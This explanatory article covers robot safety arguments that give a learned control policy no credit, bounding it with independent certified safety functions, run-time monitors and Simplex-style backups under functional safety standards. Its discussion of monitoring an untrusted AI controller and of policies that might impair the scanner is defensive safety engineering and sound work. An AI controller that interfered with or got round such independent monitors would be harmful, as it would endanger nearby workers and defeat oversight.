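# Treating the learned policy as permanently failed in robot safety arguments

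## What does it mean to treat a learned policy as permanently failed?

Industrial robots have traditionally repeated motions that an engineer programmed by hand. Some newer ones use a learned policy, a controller (usually a neural network) trained to turn sensor data into robot commands. It is hard to prove that such a policy will never move the robot's arm into a person. Treating the policy as permanently failed means assuming that it will command something dangerous whenever a person is within reach. A safety argument based on this assumption doesn't need to prove anything about the policy, because it relies on separate, certified equipment to prevent harm. It gives the policy no credit, meaning that it attributes none of the risk reduction to the policy.

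The approach comes from functional safety. Lundteigen's *Functional Safety* (2026), a textbook chapter from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, defines this as the safety that active electrical and programmable systems achieve by responding to hazardous situations. Engineers in this field specify a protective system in writing, review its code and test it against the specification. Lundteigen explains that a trained network is poorly suited to this process because its specification is only implicit in the training data, nobody can review its code like a conventional program's, and it may behave unexpectedly if the training data were incomplete.

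### The two layers of a robot cell

The robot cells at issue have two layers of control. The upper layer is the learned policy, which chooses the motions. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a common type, the vision-language-action model. At each step, the model takes in camera images, an instruction in ordinary words and, in many systems, the positions and velocities of the robot's joints. It outputs numerical motor commands that specify a gripper velocity, a torque for each joint, or a small change of pose. Some models produce a sequence of future actions from a single observation.

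The policy is a probability distribution over the next action, given the instruction and everything observed so far. Most such policies learn by imitation, which means training adjusts the network until the actions in a set of expert demonstrations become likely. That objective has no term for injury, so a policy can score well on it and still do something violent in a scene that the demonstrations never contained. The technology is also young. In *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026) graded 324 general-purpose robot models against 149 criteria of industrial readiness, and even the best model met only a fraction of them.

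The lower layer consists of safety functions, such as a monitored stop or a speed limit, which engineers build and certify to a stated reliability to prevent harm. A safety function monitors a few simple quantities and overrides the upper layer when one of them passes a limit, but it does not plan motions. Universal Robots' *Safety Functions Table* lists limits for the company's arms on joint position, joint speed, tool speed, force, momentum, stopping time and stopping distance, as well as an emergency stop and an input for external protective devices. Two schemes for work near people build on functions like these. Speed and separation monitoring slows or stops the robot so that it cannot reach an approaching person while moving. Power and force limiting keeps contact forces and pressures below injury limits.

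A component can make a robot safer without being counted in the safety argument. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Siemens engineers Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave a walking robot an onboard obstacle stop that uses laser ranging. They left it out of their safety argument because nobody had established its reliability or its independence. The stop may well prevent collisions, but the argument has to succeed without it. The permanently-failed assumption treats the learned policy the same way.

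### One protective stop, from sensor to motor

In an invented but ordinary example, a learned policy controls a fixed arm that picks items out of a bin. Each year the arm runs for 6,000 hours and people step into its reach 9,000 times, or 1.5 times per operating hour, to clear a jam or change a bin. There is no fence. A laser scanner monitors the floor around the arm and triggers a protective stop, a stop that a safety function triggers to protect people.

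The IFA, the occupational safety institute of the German Social Accident Insurance, describes such functions as a chain of three parts (2017): a sensor that detects, logic that processes and an actuator that switches. In the picking cell, the chain runs as follows.

1. A person steps into the monitored area, and the scanner signals this to a safety controller, a certified computer separate from the one that runs the policy.
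2. The safety controller evaluates the signal and orders the drives to stop.
3. The drives brake the arm while the safety controller monitors the deceleration. Once the arm stands still, the controller cuts off the energy that could turn the motors.

After the last step, the policy's commands have no effect because the motors have no energy to carry them out. The stop did not depend on the policy detecting the person, or even working at all.

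Most of the delay between detecting a person and stopping the robot is mechanical. Ding and colleagues measured or specified each stage in a cell where a light curtain, a row of light beams across an opening, detected people. The curtain responds in 11 milliseconds, the input module takes 4 to 10, the safety controller 15 to 40, and the radio link to the robot typically 30 to 39. The robot then needs between 0.3 and 1.0 seconds to stop. The worst-case total is about 1.1 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second, the speed set by the relevant standard, covers nearly 1.8 metres in that time, so the sensor in such a cell has to detect people at least that far from the hazard.

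Some protective stops leave the motors powered. A category 0 stop removes power at once, a category 1 stop brakes the robot and then removes power, and a category 2 stop brakes it and keeps the power on. The picking robot's stop is category 1. On Universal Robots' arms, an external scanner triggers a category 2 stop, and the arm loses drive power only if it exceeds a safety limit or the safety system detects a fault. The protection of a person standing beside the stopped arm therefore depends on continued monitoring that the arm stays still.

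Ding and colleagues point out that cutting a walking humanoid's power makes it fall, which is a hazard, so its safe state is a balanced stand that its own control policy has to maintain. An analyst cannot count that policy as failed and also rely on it to hold the safe state. In its simple form, the argument therefore suits machines that come to a safe rest when the power goes, such as a fixed arm.

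### Exposures, demands and reliability scales

An exposure is an occasion when a person is somewhere the robot, its tool or its load could hit them before a safety function stops the robot. For the picking robot, the analysis counts all 9,000 entries as exposures. This is cautious, because a well-placed scanner should stop the arm before the person comes close enough to touch it.

A demand is an event in which someone will be harmed unless the safety function acts. The number of demands usually differs from the number of exposures. For example, if a person leans in while the arm is moving slowly away on the far side of the bin, there is an exposure but no demand.

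Safety engineers sort safety functions by how often demands arrive. Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) describes the three modes in IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety. In low-demand mode, demands come no more than once a year, and in high-demand mode they come more often. In continuous mode, the function keeps the equipment safe as part of normal operation, as a permanently active speed limit does. Omron's *What Is A Mode Of Operation?* explains that a demand-mode function does not affect the equipment until a demand arrives.

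The mode determines which reliability measure to use. A safety function can fail without anyone noticing. For example, a contact can weld shut with no visible effect until it needs to open. If demands are rare, the function may have already failed by the time one arrives, so the useful measure is the PFD, the average probability that a safety function fails when a demand arrives. In Lundteigen's example, a PFD of 0.005 means that the function may fail no more than once in 200 demands. If demands come many times a day, one will follow an undetected failure almost at once, so the useful measure is the PFH, the average frequency of dangerous failures of a safety function, per hour. *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025) adds that using a PFD target when demands are frequent can lead designers to over-engineer the function.

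Two graded scales turn these numbers into requirements. The safety integrity level (SIL) runs from 1 to 4 and comes from IEC 61508. The performance level (PL) runs from a to e and comes from ISO 13849, which most machine builders use. The table combines the bands from Lundteigen's *Functional Safety* chapter with those from a companion chapter in *Machine Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026).

| SIL | PFD (low demand) | PFH (high demand or continuous) | PL with a matching PFH |
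|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | a |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | b (above 3 × 10⁻⁶) or c (below it) |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | d |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | e |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | none; machinery standards do not use SIL 4 |

A higher safety integrity level (SIL) requires a lower failure rate and also stricter standards for hardware architecture, software, procedures and tools, because the calculated failure rates do not capture every kind of failure.

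A performance level (PL) applies to the whole chain from sensor to motor, and the failure rates of the parts add up. Ding and colleagues cite a Siemens reference design for an emergency stop in which detection contributes 0.91 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, evaluation 5.00 × 10⁻⁹, and the two switches that cut the power 1.45 × 10⁻⁹. The total, about 7.35 × 10⁻⁹, meets PL e. Universal Robots rates each safety function of its arms at PL d, with a PFH below 1.8 × 10⁻⁷, and anyone who connects a scanner has to add the scanner's PFH.

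### The assumption, stated exactly

Treating the learned policy as permanently failed means assuming that, at any moment, it may issue the most dangerous command the robot can carry out, and that it does so on every exposure.

Treating the policy as failed therefore means assuming that it may send wrong commands, not only that it may stop sending them. For a fixed arm, a controller that stops sending commands is often fairly harmless. Machine safety engineers have long had to consider worse failures. IFA gives the example of rollers that cannot trap an operator's hand while the control system works, but a fault could reverse their direction so that they draw the hand in. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which a driverless taxi dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street because its software misread the situation and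 commanded the vehicle to pull over when it should have stayed where it was.

For the picking robot, the analyst has to consider the arm swinging at full speed towards someone's head, pressing a person's hand against the edge of the bin, or flinging the item in its gripper. The policy might do any of these without warning, even after months of faultless picking. The analyst considers separately whether the safety functions can deal with each of them.

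If the analysis assumes a dangerous command, every exposure counts as a demand on the safety function. For the picking robot, this means 9,000 demands a year, whether or not the policy ever errs. That rate is well within high-demand mode, so PFH is the relevant measure. If an analyst instead credited the policy with no more than one dangerous command in 10,000 entries, the count would drop to at most 0.9 demands a year, and the same scanner, controller and drives would operate in low-demand mode.

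The assumption of permanent failure is part of the safety analysis and doesn't describe how the robot behaves. In operation the policy picks items, and its developers try to make it do so smoothly and gently, if only for commercial reasons. Nobody disconnects it, and no monitor checks it for mistakes. The scanner stops the arm at each of the 9,000 entries under either analysis. The assumption changes only how many of those stops the analyst counts as having prevented an injury: all of them, instead of the few, or perhaps none, at which the arm was really about to hit someone.

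### The argument in premises

The argument for the picking robot, or for any similar cell, needs six premises.

1. On every exposure, the learned policy issues the most dangerous command available to it.
2. Every hazard that such a command can create lies inside the envelope, which is the set of hazards and operating conditions for which engineers specified and validated the safety functions. The robot also works only under those conditions.
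3. Inside the envelope, coverage is complete. Coverage is the share of dangerous situations in which the safety function prevents the harm, so this premise means that a safety function in working order always detects the danger and acts in time.
4. The safety functions fail dangerously no more often than their stated PFH or PFD.
5. Nothing that the policy does makes the safety functions fail more often than that, and neither does any common-cause failure, meaning the failure of two or more components through one shared cause.
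6. The rate of harm that remains under premises 1 to 5 is tolerable for the hazard in question.

Conclusion: the robot is acceptably safe, whatever the learned policy does.

Premise 1 is a stipulation that hardly anyone would believe as a description of a working robot. Test results showing that the policy is careful don't weaken the argument; they only mean that the analysis was stricter than necessary. Premises 2 to 5, however, are factual claims about the safety functions and their surroundings, and they can be false. For instance, IFA notes that a light curtain is unsuitable where people need protection from flying debris, and a floor scanner would do no better against an item that the arm has thrown. If one of these premises is false, the analyst cannot reply that the policy would probably never have thrown anything, because premise 1 already treats the policy as failed.

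## Do functional safety standards and the law support the assumption?

No standard requires engineers to treat a learned policy as permanently failed, but several allow it. The machinery standards give ordinary controllers so little credit that they come close to treating those controllers as permanently failed too.

### The conditions in IEC 61508

In the vocabulary of IEC 61508, the robot arm is the equipment under control and the learned policy belongs to the arm's ordinary control system. The failures of that control system place demands on the safety functions. IEC 61508 nevertheless lets it stay outside the safety-related category, where the standard's strict rules for software, tools and procedures do not apply, on four conditions:

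1. The safety analysis allows for a dangerous failure rate of the control system above 10⁻⁵ per hour.
2. The developers demonstrate that the control system achieves the rate the analysis allows for.
3. They determine all its reasonably foreseeable dangerous failure modes.
4. The control system is separate and independent from all the safety-related systems.

Omron's *Do Control Systems That Place Demands On A Safety-Related System Have To …* (2025) reproduces this summary from a 2005 IEC text, which places the conditions in clause 7.5.2.4 of Part 1. The standard's second edition, published in 2010 and still in force, keeps the substance of those conditions.

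The threshold of 10⁻⁵ failures per hour is the upper limit of SIL 1 for functions that face frequent demands. Anyone who claims a lower failure rate for a controller is claiming that it performs as well as a safety function, and has to build it as one. HSE, the British workplace safety regulator, applies the same threshold in its guidance for major hazard sites.

The permanently-failed assumption meets the two conditions about rates without any work on the policy. People step into the picking robot's reach 1.5 times per operating hour, so the analysis allows for 1.5 dangerous failures per hour, which is 150,000 times the threshold. The policy doesn't have to be tested against this rate, because no policy can do worse than issue a dangerous command at every entry. The entry rate does need evidence, and it depends partly on the policy, because a clumsy policy causes more jams that people have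 to step in to clear.

IEC 61508 would also permit a less severe assumption. An analyst could assume that the policy issues at most one dangerous command in 10,000 entries, which would allow for 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures per hour, still fifteen times the threshold. Without certifying the policy, an analyst could claim no better than about one dangerous command in 150,000 entries, or one in almost 17 years of the robot's operation. Either claim would need supporting evidence, such as operating data from similar applications. The standard therefore doesn't require an analyst to give the policy zero credit, but doing so avoids the need for that evidence.

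Determining the failure modes requires an argument. For a conventional controller, engineers can list causes and their effects, such as an output stuck at its last value or a restart after a power cut. Nobody can list the causes for a large neural network, but engineers can list the physical effects of any sequence of commands that the drives and gripper will accept. The arm's reach, speed, torque and load limit those effects, as do the objects it can pick up. The picking robot's list must include crushing and throwing as well as striking. Assuming a high failure rate does not make up for leaving an effect off the list.

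Designers also need to argue for independence, and a separate safety controller is only part of that argument. HSE expects them to define how they achieve independence wherever two systems share an interface, power supply, wiring route, environment, maintenance procedures or maintenance staff. For the picking robot, this means examining the shared electrical supply and the people who can change both the policy and the scanner's settings. A policy that can alter or impair the scanner would not be independent of it, however cautious the assumed failure rate.

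The standard also limits how much risk reduction one safety-related system can provide. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of Part 1's third edition, sets the lowest allowed target failure measure at 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour for frequent demands, or a PFD of 10⁻⁵ for rare ones. If no credit is taken for the policy, this limit applies to all the risk reduction expected from the protective stop. HSE uses the term "high integrity protective systems" for electronic systems that are the primary means of reducing a risk under frequent demands. It warns that they do not remove the need for inherently safer design, and it prefers simple technical solutions to complex ones. A lighter arm with a padded gripper would lower the risk at the picking cell without relying on the scanner.

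### Credit for ordinary controllers in process plants and machinery

Process plants have explicit rules for how much a safety analysis can rely on an uncertified controller, which is termed the basic process control system in IEC 61511, the functional safety standard for chemical plants, refineries and similar sites. When the controller's failure starts a dangerous sequence, analysts may not assume a failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour. When it acts as a protection layer, for example by closing a valve as a tank nears overflowing, they may credit it with a risk reduction factor of at most 10, meaning a tenfold cut in the frequency of the accident.

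That protective action must be independent of the failure that started the sequence. Suppose the picking robot's policy had learned to slow down near people. If the danger is a wrong command from the policy, slowing down is not an independent safeguard, because the same network produces both. Under the process industry's rules, the policy would then get no credit as a protection layer. It could still get some credit for rarely issuing the wrong command.

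A plant that credits a learned policy with rare errors would have to keep counting those errors, including after each retraining. IEC 61511-2, the 2003 guidelines for applying the standard, recommends that operators periodically check how often demands on the safety function occur. If the rate exceeds the original assumption, the function may need a different SIL. An operator who treats the policy as permanently failed has to count only the entries.

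The machinery standards have no comparable allowance. IEC's technical specification *Safety of machinery* (TS 63394, 2023) excludes the basic process control system as a risk reduction measure. It also excludes layer of protection analysis, in which process engineers count independent safeguards and multiply their effects.

The same specification allows for a demand rate lower than the rate at which a safety function triggers, so an analyst could still argue for fewer than 9,000 demands a year at the picking cell.

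Even a successful argument would change less in machinery than under IEC 61508. There, a cut to 0.9 demands a year would change the protective stop's target from a frequency of dangerous failure per hour (PFH) to a probability of dangerous failure on demand (PFD). The main body of IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2021), the machinery standard IEC 62061, covers only high-demand and continuous mode. TS 63394 does not address low-demand mode either, but has a separate category of "rarely activated safety functions", which designers build for high-demand mode even though demands are rare. The picking robot's stop would therefore keep its PFH target, and any benefit from crediting the policy would have to come from a lower required level.

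### How machinery standards score the probability of a hazardous event

ISO 13849-1 provides a risk graph for choosing the required performance level. The graph branches on three yes-or-no questions: whether the injury could be serious, whether people are exposed often or for long, and whether they could avoid the harm.

The picking robot could cause serious injury, and a person would have little chance to dodge a fast arm. Someone enters every 40 minutes on average. The standard's guidance allows the lower exposure rating when people enter no more than once every 15 minutes and are exposed for at most a twentieth of the operating time, which here means two minutes per entry. The graph leads to PL d if the entries are that short and to PL e if they are longer.

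None of the three questions concerns how often the machine does something dangerous, so the graph's default is close to the permanently-failed assumption. A 2015 amendment added an exception to the guidance that lets the analyst lower the required level by one if they can justify a low probability of the hazardous event. The justification can use reliability data and the accident history of comparable machines, which must present the same risk and use the same technology. The guidance warns that few accidents may only show that the protective measures worked. A record of injury-free picking behind a laser scanner would have this weakness as evidence for the policy.

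IEC 62061 explicitly scores the probability of the hazardous event, from 1 for negligible to 5 for very high. Under its guidance, the assessor adds this score to scores for the frequency of exposure and the difficulty of avoiding harm, then uses the total and the severity of the injury to look up a safety integrity level (SIL). The assessor should normally choose 5 for the probability, to reflect production pressure and the worst case, and needs positive reasons to use a lower number.

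The table applies the scores and matrix from the 2005 edition to the picking robot. The right-hand column shows the case where the analyst has persuaded an assessor that the policy rarely creates a hazardous event.

| | Policy treated as failed | Policy credited |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of exposure | 5 | 5 |
| Probability of the hazardous event | 5 | 2 |
| Difficulty of avoiding harm | 3 | 3 |
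| Total | 13 | 10 |
| Required level if the injury could be fatal | SIL 3 | SIL 2 |
| Required level if it could break a limb or cost a finger | SIL 2 | SIL 1 |

Crediting the policy lowers the required level by one in both standards. For the picking robot, that would mean PL c instead of PL d under ISO 13849-1, or one SIL lower under IEC 62061. ISO 13849-1 allows no larger reduction, however good the policy is. The starting levels also differ. For a possibly fatal blow, IEC 62061 requires SIL 3, which corresponds to PL e, while ISO 13849-1 requires PL d. The choice of scoring method can therefore matter as much as the choice to credit the policy.

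### What ISO 10218 requires of robots

Industrial robots have their own standard, ISO 10218, which ISO revised in 2025. It takes precedence where it differs from the general machinery standards. Part 1 covers the robot as its manufacturer supplies it, and Part 2 covers the finished application, including the cell and its safeguards.

The 2011 edition required the safety-related parts of a robot's control system to meet PL d with a category 3 structure, in which a single fault does not cause the loss of the safety function, unless a risk assessment justified something else. The 2025 edition sets requirements separately for each safety function, such as stops, speed limits and position limits. It also introduces two classes of robot, with lower requirements for small machines that move slowly and exert little force. It incorporates the rules for work near people that ISO previously published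 as a separate specification, including those for speed and separation monitoring and for power and force limiting.

These requirements depend on the robot's physical capabilities and the function, not on the source of the motion commands. A fast arm's protective stop must be equally reliable whether an engineer wrote the task program by hand or a neural network generates each movement. Conventional task programs were never certified either, so a robot integrator who gives a learned policy no credit is following normal practice with a new kind of controller.

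Part 2 leaves the integrator to assess the risks of each application, and a learned policy makes that assessment harder. A hand-written program follows a known path, so the integrator can check that path for places where the arm could crush someone against a fixture. A learned policy may choose any path, so every fixture within reach is a possible crushing point unless certified position limits keep the arm away from it.

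### ISO/IEC TR 5469 and its successor

Most functional safety standards predate the wide use of machine learning. *Artificial intelligence* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) was the first joint attempt by ISO and IEC to address AI in functional safety. It notes that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI and that some explicitly forbid it. Its scope includes AI inside a safety function, AI used to develop one, and conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment. The picking robot belongs to the last group. As a technical report, the document provides information but sets no requirements, and it is mostly about AI inside safety functions.

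TR 5469 sorts applications by the role that AI plays in them:

| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, and able to make automatic decisions in it |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, but unable to make automatic decisions, as in some diagnostic uses |
| B1 | Used only to develop a safety-related system, with automatic decisions about the resulting function |
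| B2 | Used only to develop a safety-related system, without such decisions |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it because of segregation and control of the AI's behaviour |

A policy that earns no credit falls under level C or D. In an ordinary analysis it would be at C, because its mistakes affect how often demands occur. The permanently-failed assumption removes most of this effect, since the analysis already counts every exposure as a demand. But the policy can still influence the number of exposures, for instance by causing jams, and it may also be able to interfere with the scanner or the safety controller. A developer who wants to place the policy at level D has to rule out both, which again depends on showing independence.

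The report also describes ways of building a system around an AI component. One uses a detection mechanism to decide when to switch away from the AI. Another uses a supervision function with constraints that keep the system's behaviour within safe limits. Others combine redundant or diverse components. The picking robot's speed and position limits follow the supervision pattern. They work without checking whether the policy is working properly, whereas a mechanism that switches away from a malfunctioning network must first detect the malfunction. If it checks for unfamiliar camera images, for example, it can miss a dangerous command produced from a familiar one. Such a mechanism is therefore a poor fit for an argument that does not depend on the policy's internal state.

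AI technology is also sorted into three classes. In class I, developers can apply existing functional safety standards to the AI. In class II, they cannot apply them fully, but they can identify the properties the AI needs and use additional methods to achieve them. In class III, no such approach is known. A large vision-language-action model would probably fall into class III today, because nobody has a complete specification of what it should do or a transparent model of how it does it.

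ISO and IEC began work on a successor, TS 22440, to turn this information into requirements. TS 22440 was still a draft in February 2025, when IEC circulated a draft third edition of IEC 61508-1 for comment and voting. The IEC 61508-1 draft applies to class I software directly and to class II software together with TS 22440, and it names no route for class III software. Under those terms, a developer could not certify a class III policy as a safety function, but could still use it as an ordinary controller behind certified safety functions.

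The third edition is close to publication. The catalogue entry for IEC's 2026 text shows that voting closed on 13 November 2026 and still lists the clarification about AI among the main changes. The 61508 Association, an industry group that nominates experts to the British committee, gives early 2027 as the expected publication date in *Standards Development*.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

In the European Union, a machine must meet legal safety requirements before anyone may sell it. Lundteigen explains that the law states these requirements at a high level, and the European Commission lists standards that provide the detail. The 2006 Machinery Directive still applies in December 2026, but Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 replaces it on 20 January 2027.

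Both laws require manufacturers to design control systems so that hardware faults, software faults and errors in the control logic do not lead to hazardous situations. This fits the permanently-failed assumption well, because a wrong command from a learned policy is an error in the control logic, and the manufacturer has to show that it does not endanger anyone. Neither law specifies whether the manufacturer should do this by making such errors rare or by making them harmless.

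The Regulation adds rules for machine learning. Annex I lists products for which the manufacturer must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to assess conformity. The list includes safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". It also includes machinery with such systems embedded, but the notified body then assesses only those systems. A learned policy that only chooses how to pick items is not on the list. If the builder of the picking cell replaced the laser scanner with a camera and a self-evolving network that detected people, the list would cover that network.

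The Regulation's definition of a safety function supports this boundary. It covers a function that serves as a protective measure and whose failure could increase the risk. A policy may have learned to move gently around people, but this behaviour is hard to describe as a protective measure if the manufacturer's risk assessment does not rely on it. A manufacturer that did rely on it would have a weaker case that it is not a protective measure.

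Manufacturers who keep machine learning out of safety functions therefore avoid a mandatory outside assessment for which few established methods exist. The size of this benefit depends on the meaning of "self-evolving", which the Regulation does not define. On a narrow reading, the term covers only systems that go on learning after sale, which would exclude a network whose parameters the developer had frozen, even inside a safety function. On a wider reading, it covers any behaviour that came from training. A manufacturer who uses no learning in safety functions does not need to know which reading is correct.

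The assumption may bring a larger benefit under the rules for updates. A company that substantially modifies a machine takes on the legal duties of its manufacturer. A modification counts as substantial if the original manufacturer did not plan for it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk in a way that calls for certain new protective measures. Retraining could clearly do this if the safety argument relies on the policy behaving well. But if the argument already assumes that the policy gives the most dangerous command at every exposure, a retrained policy cannot do anything worse than the argument assumes, provided the robot, its tools and its tasks stay the same. This reading follows from the wording of the rules, but no court has tested it.

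Some rules about learning still apply to a policy kept outside the safety functions. The Regulation requires that control systems with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy do not cause the machine to act beyond its "defined task and movement space". Certified limits on joint position can enforce the movement space but not the task, because an arm that throws an item across the cell may stay within all its position limits while doing something that no one defined as its task. The Regulation also requires that people can correct the machine at all times to keep it safe, and that the risk assessment covers hazards that could arise from the intended evolution of its behaviour. A manufacturer can meet some of these requirements by treating the policy as failed, but still has to define the task and show how the robot stays within it.

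### The Simplex architecture and run-time assurance

Engineers separated untrusted controllers from trusted safeguards long before robots used neural networks. HSE describes protective interlocks in process plants that prevent an operator or a control system from taking actions that could create a hazard. An interlock on a reactor valve works the same way whether the wrong command comes from an operator or a software fault.

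In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed this idea into the Simplex architecture so that engineers could upgrade control software on a running system without risking an accident if the new version was faulty. Sha set out the general case in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). The architecture combines a complex controller that performs well but may contain errors, a simple controller that engineers can verify, and decision logic that switches between them.

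The decision logic uses a recovery region, a set of states from which the simple controller can keep the system safe. Engineers can calculate such a region for a system that behaves approximately linearly. Let x be the difference between the system's current state and its target state, and let the system under the simple controller follow ẋ = Ax. The engineers find a positive definite matrix P for which AᵀP + PA is negative definite. The quantity xᵀPx then always falls while the simple controller is running. If every state with xᵀPx ≤ 1 also respects the physical limits, such as the length of a track or the maximum motor voltage, that set is a recovery region, because a system that starts inside it stays inside.

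The complex controller may do anything while the state remains in the recovery region. Before a command can take the state outside that region, the decision logic switches to the simple controller. The proof does not depend on the quality of the complex controller, so it holds for every command that controller could issue. This is the closest precedent for treating a learned policy as failed.

A protective stop is a basic version of the scheme. The simple controller only brakes the arm, and the recovery region is the set of situations in which the arm can stop before a person reaches it. In Ding and colleagues' light-curtain cell, the boundary is almost 1.8 metres from the hazard. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so it needs a more capable backup. Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated main flight controller has a secondary controller based on the older, well-proven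 control laws of the 747.

Aviation now calls the general approach run-time assurance. The standards body ASTM International published a practice for it in 2017, F3269, which describes how to bound the behaviour of an aircraft function too complex for conventional certification. Assurance depends on the monitor and the backup. The US Air Force has flown a related system on the F-16 since 2014, with the human pilot as the untrusted controller. The system predicts the aircraft's path, compares it with a terrain map, and takes control shortly before an otherwise unavoidable crash, rolling the aircraft upright and pulling up. It has saved several pilots who had lost consciousness or become disoriented.

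The F-16 system is only a partial precedent for the assumption. Its designers did not have to suppose that the pilot flies at the ground on every sortie, and they could accept a backup that would be inadequate if pilots did. Simplex and run-time assurance show that a system can stay safe whatever the complex controller commands, as long as the monitor and the backup work, but they do not show how often the controller will need the backup. That frequency matters because real monitors and brakes sometimes fail, and the permanently-failed assumption sets it to the highest possible value.

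## What hazard rate results, and how much would crediting the policy change it?

Under the permanently-failed assumption, the picking robot's protective stop receives 9,000 demands a year, but very few would end in harm because the stop almost always works. The relevant figure is the hazard rate, the frequency of demands that arrive while the safety function is in a failed state. *Demand rate and risk reduction for safety instrumented systems* (Hokstad, 2014) defines it this way and derives approximations for it in which each demand also serves as a test. A similar calculation shows how much the hazard rate depends on the policy.

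### Deriving the hazard rate

Suppose that the safety function works at the start of a test interval of T hours, that hidden dangerous failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, and that demands arrive at random at an average rate of δ per hour. A hidden failure has no effect until a demand arrives or the test at the end of the interval finds it. If a demand comes first, the function doesn't respond and a hazardous event follows. Either way, the operator then takes the robot out of service until someone repairs the function.

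1. If the function fails u hours into the interval, T − u hours remain before the test.
2. The probability that no demand arrives in those hours is e^(−δ(T−u)), so the probability of a hazardous event is 1 − e^(−δ(T−u)).
3. If failures are rare (λT far below 1), the probability of a failure in a short time du is about λ du. Adding up over the whole interval gives the expected number of hazardous events per interval: λ∫₀ᵀ[1 − e^(−δ(T−u))]du = λ[T − (1 − e^(−δT))/δ].
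4. Dividing by T gives the hazard rate per hour:

**Hazard rate ≈ λ[1 − (1 − e^(−δT))/(δT)]**

The product δT is the average number of demands per test interval.

The approximation agrees well with more detailed models. Tveit (2015), in *Safety Instrumented Systems operated in the Intermediate Demand Mode*, simulated a single-channel safety system, including repair time, that failed once a year on average and was tested ten times a year. For demand rates from 0.1 to 10,000 a year, the approximation was always slightly higher than the simulated value, by at most about 6%. *An Exact Formula for the Hazardous Event Frequency* provides a closed-form solution for cases that need more precision.

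### Why the hazard rate has a ceiling

When demands are rare, the formula reduces to δ × λT/2. The second factor, λT/2, is the PFD, because a hidden failure lasts for half the test interval on average. In this range, twice as many demands produce twice as many hazardous events.

When demands are frequent, the fraction in the formula shrinks towards zero and the hazard rate approaches λ. Almost every hidden failure then meets a demand before the next test, but each causes only one hazardous event, because that event exposes the failure and the robot goes out of service. Analog Devices' *Why 'Hazardous Event Rate' Matters* likewise states that the hazardous event rate cannot exceed the rate of undetected dangerous failures, even in continuous mode.

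For a single-channel function, that failure rate is the PFH. The permanently-failed assumption therefore gives a finite hazard rate that an analyst can read from the safety function's data sheet. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Calculation of PFH* notes that railway engineers sometimes call the PFH itself the hazard rate.

With the failure rate and test interval used below, the picking robot's stop has a PFD of 5.4 × 10⁻⁴. Multiplying this by 9,000 demands a year would give almost five hazardous events a year, about 4,500 times the correct figure. That calculation counts one failure again at every later entry, as if people kept walking up to a robot that had already failed to stop.

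The same multiplication can also make test schedules impractical. *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) gives the example of a gas flare system that is allowed at most one hazardous event in 10,000 years. When demands rise from 2 to 20 a year, the permitted PFH stays the same, but the permitted PFD falls tenfold and the tests needed rise from about 4 a year to 36.

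The ceiling holds only if the robot stops working once someone knows that its safety function has failed. Tveit also modelled a plant that keeps running during repairs, which took just under two days on average. At 10,000 demands a year, the simulated hazard rate was about 51 a year, compared with about 1 for a plant that shut down. If the operator of the picking cell ran one eight-hour shift with a scanner known to have failed, the analysis would have to count 12 hazardous events in that shift. IEC TS 63394 rules this out because it allows a restart only after repair.

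### The picking robot with no credit

Universal Robots' published ceiling of 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour can serve as λ. The test interval is one year, or 6,000 operating hours, which matches the longest interval that IEC 62061 allows for SIL 2 functions whose non-electronic parts need functional tests. With a demand at every entry, δT is 9,000 and the hazard rate is within about 0.01% of the ceiling:

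1.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour × 6,000 hours ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻³ hazardous events a year

That is roughly one event every 930 years for a single cell, or about one a year across 1,000 cells. The calculation counts only operating hours. If the safety function could fail just as often while the cell was switched off, the annual figure would be 1.6 × 10⁻³.

The hazard rate hardly depends on the number of entries. Doubling them to 18,000 a year would raise the rate by less than 0.01%, so a rough count is good enough for this calculation. Testing more often, at monthly intervals, would lower the rate by only about 0.1%, because people enter every 40 minutes and someone would almost always enter after a failure before the next test found it.

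The hazard rate is, however, directly proportional to λ, which is an upper limit chosen by the manufacturer. Universal Robots explains that it updated its PFH values to allow more flexibility in design when supply chains are under strain. The true failure rate may therefore be lower. MiR's *Safety functions overview* also lists a PFH for each safety function of a mobile robot.

### The picking robot with partial credit

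Suppose the analyst credits the policy by assuming it issues dangerous commands at only some entries. The table applies the formula with the same failure rate and yearly tests.

| Dangerous commands assumed | Demands a year | Hazardous events a year per cell | Reduction from no credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| At every entry (no credit) | 9,000 | 1.08 × 10⁻³ | – |
| One per 100 entries | 90 | 1.07 × 10⁻³ | 1% |
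| One per 1,000 entries | 9 | 9.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 11% |
| One per 10,000 entries | 0.9 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.9-fold |
| One per 100,000 entries | 0.09 | 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 23-fold |
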